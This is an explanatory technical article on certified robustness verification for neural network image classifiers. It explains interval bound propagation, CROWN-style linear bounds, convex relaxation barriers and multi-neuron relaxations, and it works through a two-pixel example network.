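# Tightness of certified robustness bounds and the choice of perturbation model

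## What does a certified robustness bound promise?

Certified robustness is a guarantee about how a machine-learning classifier behaves near a particular input. Neural networks that label images can switch to a wrong answer after a change too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Testing can find them but cannot rule them out, because even a small image can be altered in more ways than anyone could try. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input in a precisely defined set changes the network's answer, so it rules out adversarial examples within that set. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs.

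Verifiers often compute a proven lower bound on the network's worst-case performance, which takes less computation than finding the exact worst case. The network passes if this bound is good enough. When the bound is far below the worst case, a robust network can fail the check. The size of the gap depends on the network, the method and the shape of the set of altered inputs.

### Scores, margins and the worst case

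A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and gives every class a score. The class with the highest score is the answer. Write f_y(x) for the score of the correct class y and f_j(x) for the score of a rival class j. The margin against that rival is

m_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x).

A classifier does not output an incorrect class while the correct class's margin over it is positive. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes and so nine margins, one for each incorrect class, and its answer stays right as long as all nine stay positive.

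The perturbation set S, also known as the perturbation model, is the exact set of changed inputs that a certificate covers. It usually surrounds a nominal input x₀, the unaltered image. The verification problem, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, state in nearly the same form, is to find the smallest margin over all rivals and all of S,

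min over j ≠ y, min over x in S, of m_j(x),

and to check that it is positive.

Finding this minimum margin exactly is NP-hard for the usual networks, so a verifier commonly computes a certified bound instead, a number proved to be no greater than the true minimum. If the bound is positive, the minimum is too, and the input is certified. If the bound is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may have an adversarial example in S or the bound may just be loose. The closer the bound is to the true minimum, the tighter it is.

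A single loose bound can prevent a robust image from being certified. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, ran two versions of one verification method on an image of a handwritten 8. The version with fewer constraints, which needs less computation, proved the image safe against eight of the nine other digits. Against the digit 2, its lower bound on the margin was −0.0355 (with the paper's sign convention reversed), and certification requires a positive bound. The fuller version gave 0.1793 for the same pair, which showed that the image was robust.

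### Four ways to limit a change

If an image has only two pixels, a change to it can be plotted as a point in the plane. The horizontal axis shows δ₁, the change to pixel 1, and the vertical axis shows δ₂, the change to pixel 2. The origin represents no change.

The ℓ∞ ball of radius r is a square containing every change in which neither |δ₁| nor |δ₂| exceeds r. Each pixel can vary within its own interval, independently of the other. If the intervals differ in length, the region is a rectangle, and "box" refers to either shape.

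The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length √(δ₁² + δ₂²) and is a disc. If one pixel changes by the maximum amount, the other cannot change at all. The ℓ1 ball limits the sum |δ₁| + |δ₂| and is a diamond with its corners on the axes. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms as measuring the accumulated influence of a change, and the ℓ∞ norm as measuring only its largest element.

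The ℓ0 ball limits how many pixels change. For an image with two pixels, only one of which may change, the set of allowed perturbations is a cross made of the two axes. Limiting the number of pixels doesn't limit how much each one changes, so the definition also needs a range of values. Deng and colleagues use the range of valid pixel values and count a colour pixel as one pixel, although it holds three numbers.

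For two pixels, when the radius is 1 and pixel changes stay within [−1, 1], the L0 cross lies inside the L1 diamond, the diamond inside the L2 disc, and the disc inside the L∞ square. A robustness proof for the square then covers the other three shapes. In practice, people choose different radii for different norms, so they can no longer use this nesting to rank the certificates.

Many realistic changes have none of these shapes. Brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, so for a two-pixel image the possible perturbations form a segment of the diagonal δ₁ = δ₂. The perturbations from rotating an image form a curve.

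### What sound and complete mean

A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, meaning an input in S that changes the answer. Incomplete verifiers may also return "unknown".

A verifier can replace the set of outputs that the network can actually produce with a larger set that contains it and is easier to handle. This is sound because if every margin in the larger set is positive, every margin in the smaller one is too. The extra points loosen the bound only if some of their margins are lower than the true minimum. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) ties tightness to how little extra volume the replacement adds, which is a fair first intuition but not quite the right measure.

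Both words describe an algorithm, and a program may not implement its algorithm correctly. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on 26 networks trained with 206 planted counterexamples, so any claim to have verified those inputs had to be false. They found bugs in three established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The field's annual competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of the thirteen tools as having at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result.

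A proof may also fail to hold for the deployed network, because verifiers reason about exact arithmetic while deployed networks round their numbers, which makes the order of operations matter. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 if the computer adds first and as 1 if it subtracts first. They used such differences to build networks that behave incorrectly only in a chosen computing environment, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this. These networks were deliberately rigged. In an ordinary network the rounding differences should be small, and they matter most when the certified bound is barely above zero.

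### Closing in on the truth from both sides

An attack approaches the same minimum from above. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the margin and returns to S whenever a step leads outside. Whatever input it ends on belongs to S, so the margin there cannot be lower than the true minimum. Together the two methods give a bracket:

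certified bound ≤ true smallest margin ≤ lowest margin the attack has found.

If the attack reaches a margin of zero or less, the input is not robust and no sound verifier can certify it. If the attack fails, the input may or may not be robust. Zhou and colleagues, for example, planted counterexamples and designed the training to hide them from attacks such as PGD.

The same bracket works for a whole test set. Verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies, is a lower limit on the share that is truly correct and robust. The share that survives the attack is an upper limit. Maleki and Adibi report results for a small digit classifier, with each pixel free to move by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method based on linear programming certified 42% of inputs and PGD broke 10%. These two figures put the true share between 42% and 90%.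 A much slower method, based on semidefinite programming, certified 88%. The looseness of the linear method therefore accounted for at least 46 percentage points of the apparent weakness, and at most two points remain uncertain.

Verification leaves a wider range of possible values for the true robust accuracy of larger networks. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where each colour value can change by up to two steps out of 255. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image. For the standard network, it certified 66.04% of 10,000 test images and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the network had a verified accuracy of only 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. These results therefore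 don't show which network is more robust, even though the standard one has the higher verified accuracy.

Verified accuracy requires a correct answer as well as a certificate, because a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Lipschitz Thinking*, noting that a network that is confidently wrong at an input can still have a valid certificate there. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that gives the same answer to everything, which earns a certificate for every input but is useless. They add that an image an attacker has already altered can earn one too. These cases are easy to discount on a labelled test set, but in use there are no labels, and the certificate alone cannot reveal them.

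### Three gaps, of which two are looseness

A certificate can disappoint for three quite different reasons, and it helps to give each a name.

The **coverage gap** is the difference between the changes that happen in the world and those that the set S covers. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual norm balls are unlikely to cover rotations and translations of an image. A more elaborate S narrows the gap but doesn't close it. One benchmark in the competition report of Ladner and colleagues puts a generative network that produces sheared versions of a digit in front of the classifier. S is then the set of images that the generator can produce from a ball of internal settings, and the proof covers those images. No verifier can determine whether they resemble the slanted digits that people write, because that is an empirical question.

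The **enclosure gap** is the difference between S and a larger set used in its place because it is easier to compute with. The MetaRoom benchmark in the same competition concerns a camera that shifts or turns very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A single number describes the motion. The benchmark records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the motion, and the verifier checks the resulting box, which has 5,376 dimensions. A proof for the box also holds for the projected camera images. But the box contains many images that no position of the camera would produce, and a counterexample among those does not settle whether the property holds for the projected images.

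This loss can occur even when the verifier handles the network exactly. For example, the linear margin 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ has a minimum of 1.5 − √2, about 0.09, over the unit disc, so the prediction does not change anywhere in the disc. Over the square that encloses the disc, the minimum is −0.5, at the corner (1, 1), so certification fails. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the looseness of ℓ2 certificates to a step that encloses the ball in a box.

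The **relaxation gap** is the difference between the network and the simplified version of it that the verifier analyses. To compute a bound, the verifier replaces the true set of network values with a larger, simpler set, called a relaxation. This gap would remain even if S were exactly the right set and the verifier used S itself.

Only the enclosure gap and the relaxation gap make the certified bound loose, meaning lower than the true minimum over S. Better methods or more computing time can shrink both. The coverage gap depends on what S should contain, which tightness doesn't measure. If S contained only the nominal image, the bound would be easy to make exact, but the certificate would be useless because it would cover no perturbations.

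### A two-pixel network

To see looseness by itself, one needs a network whose true worst case is known and does not depend on the shape of S. The following one is small enough to check by hand. It has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, a nominal input of (0, 0) and two classes. The correct class always scores 2.5. The rival's score is the sum of two neurons, each of which applies a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The margin is therefore

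m(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the nominal input both neurons give 0 and the margin is 2.5.

Each ReLU outputs the larger of zero and its input, so the sum of the two is the largest of four numbers: 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. When both pixels lie in [−1, 1], none of these can exceed 2, so the margin cannot fall below 0.5. It reaches this worst case everywhere on the right-hand edge of the square, where x₁ = 1 and the neurons give 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂, which add up to 2.

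The smallest margin in each of the other sets is also 0.5. It can't be lower because each set lies inside the square, and it can't be higher because each set touches the right-hand edge.

| Perturbation set | Shape in the plane | Area | A worst input | True smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box [−1, 1]² | square | 4 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Unit ℓ2 ball | disc | about 3.14 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Unit ℓ1 ball | diamond | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
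| One changed pixel in [−1, 1] | cross | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Shared brightness change, x₁ = x₂ in [−1, 1] | diagonal segment | 0 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |

The network is robust over all five sets, with the same smallest margin, although their areas range from 4 to 0. The margins also stay equal when all five sets are scaled up together. If the limit of 1 becomes r, the smallest margin over each set is 2.5 − 2r, so the network stays robust for any r below 1.25.

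Even here, an attack can miss the true minimum. If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0), both neurons receive −0.5 and output zero. Small steps in any direction leave them at zero, so the gradient is zero and the search stops with a margin of 2.5. The same happens across a quarter of the square. An attack on the one-pixel set that happens to choose the second pixel gets down to 1.5. Practical attacks therefore restart from many random points. In the square, a start at (0.1, 0.6) leads to the true minimum at (1, 1).

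A sound verifier, by contrast, can never report more than 0.5 for any of the five sets, but it may report much less. The shortfall is the bound's looseness. If it is 0.5 or more, the verifier cannot certify this network, even though the network is robust.

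## Where does a bound lose tightness inside the network?

Verifiers most often handle networks that alternate between affine and ReLU layers. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector of constants b. A ReLU layer replaces each negative value with zero. Each layer is easy to bound alone, but bounds become loose because the verifier discards information as it moves from layer to layer. The two most common fast methods discard different information. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a range for each neuron and drops all information about how the neurons vary together. Linear bound propagation keeps much of that information but replaces the bend in each ReLU with straight lines.

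### Interval bound propagation

IBP starts from an interval for each pixel and computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. An affine layer turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

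where |W| is the matrix W with the minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because each input can move either way, so a weight of −3 widens the output as much as a weight of 3. At a ReLU, the verifier applies the function to both ends of the interval, and [l, u] becomes [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Each IBP step gives the exact range of each neuron if the incoming values fill a box, but after the first layer they rarely do. Neurons that share inputs have linked values, and IBP loses this link when it encloses the values in a new box. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the new box contains combinations of values that are possible for each neuron individually but that the network cannot produce jointly.

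The two-pixel network shows this in its first layer. Its neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so every entry of |W| is 1. Over the box [−1, 1]², both neurons receive values in [−2, 2] and output values in [0, 2]. The certified bound is

2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5,

although the true smallest margin is 0.5. For the first neuron to output 2, x₂ must be 1, and for the second to output 2, x₂ must be −1. The only input that gives 2 at both is (2, 0), which is outside the box. The margin there is indeed −1.5, so IBP has found the margin at an input twice as far away as the perturbation set allows.

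For networks without ReLUs, this loss has an exact formula. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the true output radius of two linear layers, |W₂W₁|ε, with IBP's radius, |W₂||W₁|ε, where ε is the vector of pixel radii. The true formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so opposite effects can cancel. In the running example, when both neurons are active, raising x₂ raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. IBP instead adds the sizes of the two effects.

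The two formulas agree only if, for each pixel and each output, all the routes through the hidden neurons push the output in the same direction. When the combined matrix W₂W₁ is d × d and no weight is zero, this condition means that only 2d − 1 of the matrix's d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

Cancellation also matters when a verifier computes the margin. Suppose the correct class scores 3h and the rival scores 2h, where h is a neuron with values in [0, 1]. The margin is h, which is never negative, but bounding the two scores separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 2 = −2. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting one row of weights from the other before bounding the margin, which brought small but consistent gains in their experiments.

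### The triangle around a ReLU

A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the perturbation set. It is then linear, because it either passes its input on unchanged or always outputs zero. It is unstable if its input interval [l, u] satisfies l < 0 < u, which puts the ReLU's bend inside the interval.

At an unstable ReLU, IBP keeps only the ends of the two intervals. As *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates, this replaces the bent graph with a full rectangle and discards the relation between the neuron's input z and its output h. The triangle relaxation keeps more of that relation. It requires

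h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which describes a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). On [−2, 2], the rectangle has an area of 8 and the triangle an area of 2. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, show that the triangle is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU, though relaxing several neurons together can be tighter.

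The two lower sides of the triangle follow the ReLU exactly. The upper side lies above it, and the gap is largest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line has the value

−ul/(u − l).

On [−2, 2] this largest error is 1. On [−0.1, 2] it is just under 0.1, so a neuron that is barely unstable adds little error. Among intervals of a given width, the one centred on zero has the largest error, a quarter of the width.

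### Linear bounds, step by step

A linear programming solver can use the triangles of all the neurons at once, but this is slow on large networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which, like the closely related DeepPoly, uses just one line above and one line below each ReLU. Each method produces a single linear function of the pixels that does not exceed the margin anywhere in the perturbation set.

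The verifier first chooses two lines that bound each unstable ReLU. The upper line is the upper side of the triangle. The lower line can be any αz with α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the running example, both neurons have the interval [−2, 2], so the upper line is z/2 + 1.

Next comes backward substitution. The verifier writes the margin in terms of the last hidden layer's outputs and replaces each output with one of its lines. Because the aim is a lower bound, it uses the lower line for an output with a positive coefficient and the upper line for one with a negative coefficient. It then writes the inputs of those neurons in terms of the layer before, and repeats the process until only pixels remain. Both neurons in the example have a coefficient of −1, so

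m ≥ 2.5 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = 0.5 − x₁.

The x₂ terms have cancelled, which IBP could not achieve.

The last step, concretisation, is to minimise this linear function over the perturbation set. For a box with radius r in every pixel, the minimum is the function's value at the centre minus r times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Other sets need other formulas. Here the bound is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is one unit tighter than IBP's but still one unit below the network's true minimum, so the network again fails the check.

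The right-hand edge of the box, where the true margin is smallest, shows where each unit goes. The last row gives the margin that follows from each column.

| Input | True neuron outputs | Values on the upper lines | Values used by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Margin | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

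At (1, 1) the second neuron's input is exactly 0, where the ReLU bends and the upper line has its largest error. This error of 1 accounts for all the looseness of the linear bound. IBP is looser by one more unit at the same neuron, because it allows an output of 2, as if x₂ were −1. At (1, 0) the two neurons contribute equally to the looseness of each bound.

The choice of lower line can make a considerable difference. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN frees the slope, which raised the average certified radius by 19% to 26% on large digit and CIFAR-10 networks, for roughly twice the computing time. α-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), adjusts every slope α by gradient steps to raise the final bound. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any point. In the two-pixel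 network, α-CROWN doesn't improve on the bound of −0.5, because the calculation never uses the lower lines. The full triangles also give −0.5.

### When the simpler method wins

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes IBP as the fastest and loosest of these methods, α-CROWN as the slowest and tightest, and DeepPoly as in between. This is usually right, but IBP can give tighter bounds than CROWN. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied both to digit classifiers trained to have tight IBP bounds. Such training remains common because training with tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The table shows the verified error, which is 100% minus the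 verified accuracy. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Radius of the box | Verified error with IBP | Verified error with CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% |
| 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% |
| 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% |
| 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% |

At a radius of 0.3, looseness accounts for at least 54 percentage points of CROWN's error, because IBP proved that many more images robust.

CROWN's lower lines can make its bound looser than IBP's. On the interval [−1, 2], CROWN's rule selects the lower line z, which falls to −1, although a ReLU never outputs less than 0. IBP's lower bound stays at 0. If a verifier sets every lower slope to zero, the linear bound can't be looser than IBP's, provided that both use the same interval for each neuron. The weakness therefore comes from the fixed rule for choosing slopes, and α-CROWN can correct it by searching over slopes.

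### Stable neurons and intermediate bounds

In linear bound propagation, a stable neuron causes no loss of tightness, because the line that replaces its activation function equals that function over the neuron's input range. If every neuron is stable, backward substitution multiplies the weight matrices together, and the resulting bound is exact.

For example, if the nominal input of the two-pixel network is moved to (1, 0) and each pixel can change by up to 0.2, both neurons receive values between 0.6 and 1.4, so both are stable. The margin is 2.5 − 2x₁ throughout this smaller box, and linear bounds give its true minimum, 0.1. IBP still gives 2.5 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −0.3, so it fails to certify a robust input even though no neuron is unstable.

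A verifier needs intermediate bounds, the l and u of each hidden neuron, before it can tell whether a neuron is stable or choose its lines. Suppose the network had one more ReLU, whose input was the margin in the smaller box. The true range of that input is 0.1 to 0.9, so the neuron is stable. The IBP range is −0.3 to 1.3, which makes the neuron look unstable and gives its triangle an error of up to 0.24. Looseness in an earlier layer has caused an avoidable error in a later one. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes the same compounding, where weak bounds in one layer weaken the relaxation of later layers.

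Better intermediate bounds take more computation. CROWN runs a separate backward substitution for each hidden neuron, as if that neuron were the output. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, so a network twice as wide takes about eight times as long. Solving an optimisation problem for each end of each interval takes even more computation, and Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may have millions of neurons, which would mean solving millions of these problems.

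α-CROWN can adjust the slopes behind the intermediate bounds at the same time as those behind the final one. This is why Xu and colleagues could sometimes get tighter results than a linear programming solver, which works with intermediate bounds fixed in advance. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* takes another approach and encloses each hidden layer in a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose faces need not line up with the axes. Some of the faces can follow the directions that matter most to the next layer's weights, so that the shape preserves part of what a box loses.

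### Growth with radius, width and depth

If each pixel of the original example can change by r instead of 1, linear bounds give 2.5 − 3r and IBP gives 2.5 − 4r, compared with the true 2.5 − 2r. Linear bounds can therefore prove robustness only for r up to about 0.83 and IBP only up to 0.625, while the true limit is 1.25.

Both gaps grow in proportion to r here because the nominal input (0, 0) places both neurons exactly at the bend. In most networks, linear bounds are exact for very small boxes and start to loosen when the first neuron becomes unstable, while IBP is usually loose even for very small boxes. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that the ratio of the margin lost under IBP to the true loss of margin approaches a constant as the radius shrinks. The numerator of that constant sums the absolute effects along every path from input to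 output, and the denominator is the network's true sensitivity, in which opposite effects cancel.

The size of the mismatch depends strongly on the network. Mao and colleagues measure it by dividing the exact radius of the output by the radius from IBP, so 1 means no loss. They prove that for two linear layers with random weights, this ratio falls in proportion to one over the square root of the hidden layer's width. This happens because contributions with random signs partly cancel, so their sum grows only as the square root of their number, whereas IBP adds their absolute values. At a width of 500, the ratio is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is roughly 18 times as wide as the exact one.

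Adding depth loosens the bound even more, because the losses multiply. The proven upper limit on the ratio is squared for four layers and cubed for six. At a width of 500, the intervals are therefore at least 300 times too wide with four layers and more than 5,000 times too wide with six. The theorem covers linear networks before training, but the paper's measurements show the same trends in untrained ReLU networks.

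Training can increase or reduce the mismatch. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier to resist input changes of up to 2/255. After training on adversarial examples found by PGD, the ratio of the exact interval width to the IBP width was 0.001, so the IBP intervals were about a thousand times too wide near a typical input. After training against IBP itself, the ratio was 0.803. These figures describe very small boxes, in which no neuron changes state. For a small digit classifier, they also computed the exact ratio for larger boxes. The small-box estimate was off by at most 0.5% up to a radius of 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1. Most of IBP's looseness in that network therefore came from ignoring how neurons depend on each other, and neurons that change state added little.

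Recurrent networks, which apply the same step again and again, show the compounding most clearly. Xie and Alanwar give an example with a state of two numbers. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds an input that can vary by ε. The true state never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero. But an upright box around a rotated box has to be larger than the original, a problem known as the wrapping effect, and here the growth outpaces the shrinking. After t steps the IBP radius is

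2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1),

which is about 13ε after ten steps and nearly 23,000ε after fifty.

If the verifier uses discs instead of boxes, the bound in this example stays at 4.7ε, because a rotated disc is still a disc. Boxes work well when a step only multiplies each number in the state by a non-negative factor, as in the sequence model Mamba. Repeating such a step adds no looseness beyond what IBP introduces when computing the factors and inputs. Looseness therefore depends on how well the shape suits the operation, not on depth alone.

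### What interval analysis cannot prove

Training can make IBP much tighter, but *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for some simple tasks no ReLU network can remove the looseness altogether.

Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The outer two belong to a negative class and the middle one to a positive class. A perfectly robust network would classify every point correctly for all changes smaller than 1, which is half the distance between neighbours. Such networks exist. One of them is

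f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 minus the distance from zero. For changes of up to ε around the middle point, its true minimum is 1 − ε, but IBP gives 1 − 2ε and so proves robustness only for ε below 0.5.

Another network could do better, but IBP cannot prove any network robust for every ε below 1. The output must switch from negative to positive at −1 and back at 1, so it is zero at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever two inputs share an output in this way, IBP's range for some smaller interval strictly between them still includes that output. Here the shared output is zero, so the proof fails for some ε below 1.

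For networks with one hidden layer, they prove a stronger limit that applies even when the regions to certify are well separated. If points are spaced two units apart with alternating classes, IBP cannot prove any such network robust to changes of up to α once there are 2/α + 5 points, rounded up. For α = 0.5, the threshold is nine points.

These theorems don't establish why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60% at the time, when ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%, although Mirman and colleagues suggest that they explain it. The three-point result requires proofs right up to the boundary between classes, whereas benchmarks use a fixed and usually much smaller radius. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already proved that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function with IBP bounds arbitrarily close to exact. In the three-point task, deeper networks can therefore bring the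 provable radius arbitrarily close to 1, although no single network can cover every radius below 1. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a similar result for networks that compute with rounded numbers. None of these existence proofs shows that ordinary training would find such a network, or that it would be of a practical size.

The three-point obstacle is also specific to intervals. For the network f above, the upper lines around the middle point are (x + ε)/2 and (−x + ε)/2. Their sum is ε, so linear bound propagation gives the exact minimum, 1 − ε, and proves the middle point robust for every ε below 1.

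## Can better relaxations or more computation close the gap?

Linear bounds on the two-pixel network give a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin over the box, although the true margin never falls below 0.5. A verifier can close this gap by relaxing several pixels or neurons together, which describes the neurons' values more accurately, or by splitting the problem into cases that are easier to bound. Both methods work on this network. On larger networks, accurate descriptions take a lot of computation and each split can double the number of cases, so the strongest verifiers combine fairly tight bounds with selective splitting.

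### The convex barrier

In 2019, most fast verifiers relaxed each activation function separately, and Salman and colleagues showed that the same limit applied to how tight all their bounds could be. Their layer-wise framework covers any verifier that keeps affine layers exact and replaces each activation function with a convex set containing its graph. CROWN, DeepPoly and Fast-Lin fit the framework, since each uses a looser shape than the triangle, the smallest such set for a ReLU. The framework also covers verifiers that solve the dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each constraint and searches for the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. The best dual bound equals the best bound from the triangles.

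To measure how far this ceiling is from the true robustness, Salman and colleagues solved a linear program for each end of every hidden neuron's interval and then one for each rival class, which took more than 22 CPU-years in all. On ten handwritten digits, they compared the largest radius the triangle relaxation could certify with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. After ordinary or adversarial training, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. On ten CIFAR-10 images, it was 1.5 to 2 times. Some of this gap may come from PGD, which can miss closer adversarial examples.

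A second experiment separates the two causes better because it includes an exact solver. It concerns the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within the radius. The table covers a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, so its result is a range when some images remained undecided.

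| Training | Radius | Error found by PGD | Error according to the exact solver | Upper limit from the triangles | Upper limit from a faster linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on PGD examples, the bound from the triangle relaxation is loose by at least 27 percentage points. Solving the relaxation optimally tightened the bound by only about 10 points compared with the faster method. For the network trained against a relaxation, the triangle bound is within 3 points of the true value. The barrier therefore limits the verifier far more on some networks than on others.

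### Relaxing several inputs or neurons together

A triangle relates a neuron's output to its total input, but it ignores how the separate inputs make up that total. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead relax the output jointly with all the values that feed the neuron. In the two-pixel network, the first neuron outputs h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the upper side of its triangle is

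h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

The joint relaxation replaces this with two inequalities,

h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

The triangle's upper side is the average of these two limits, so the smaller limit is always at least as tight as the triangle. At (1, −1), where the neuron's true output is 0, the triangle allows outputs up to 1, but the limit 1 + x₂ allows nothing above 0.

For the second neuron, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the inequalities are h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum. Therefore −0.5 is the best lower bound that triangles can give, but a tighter bound is possible while still relaxing one neuron at a time.

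A neuron with 20 inputs can need up to 1,847,560 of these inequalities. A verifier doesn't have to list them all, because finding the one that its current solution violates most takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used this search to build two verifiers. One adds violated inequalities to a linear program, and the other uses them to pick better upper lines for backward substitution. In their experiments, even the second, faster verifier outperformed the best possible triangle-based one.

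This relaxation is the tightest possible for one neuron when the neuron's inputs fill a box. Pixels that vary within a box meet this condition, but the inputs to neurons in later layers depend on one another, and the relaxation ignores that dependence.

Other methods relax groups of neurons. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes k-ReLU, which relaxes up to k unstable neurons jointly, and PRIMA, which approximates the joint shape to keep the computation manageable. In the running example, the two neurons' inputs are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Over the box, these fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The sum h₁ + h₂ is convex, so its maximum over the diamond, 2, occurs at a corner. A joint relaxation over the diamond therefore includes h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 and gives the exact margin.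 If the verifier first replaced the diamond with the square [−2, 2]², it would add the corner (2, 2), where the sum is 4, and the benefit would disappear.

The choice of which neurons to relax together also matters. A network can compute the larger of two inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. k-ReLU gives the same bound because it groups only unstable neurons, and this network has just one. Mao and colleagues get the exact bound of 1 by relaxing the unstable neuron together with the stable neuron that carries x₂.

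A verifier can also keep its ordinary relaxation and add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude part of the relaxed set. In the two-pixel network, the cutting plane h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 rules out the combination of outputs 2 and 1, which the triangles allow at (1, 1). α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes that can link neurons in different layers.

### Why no fixed relaxation is always exact

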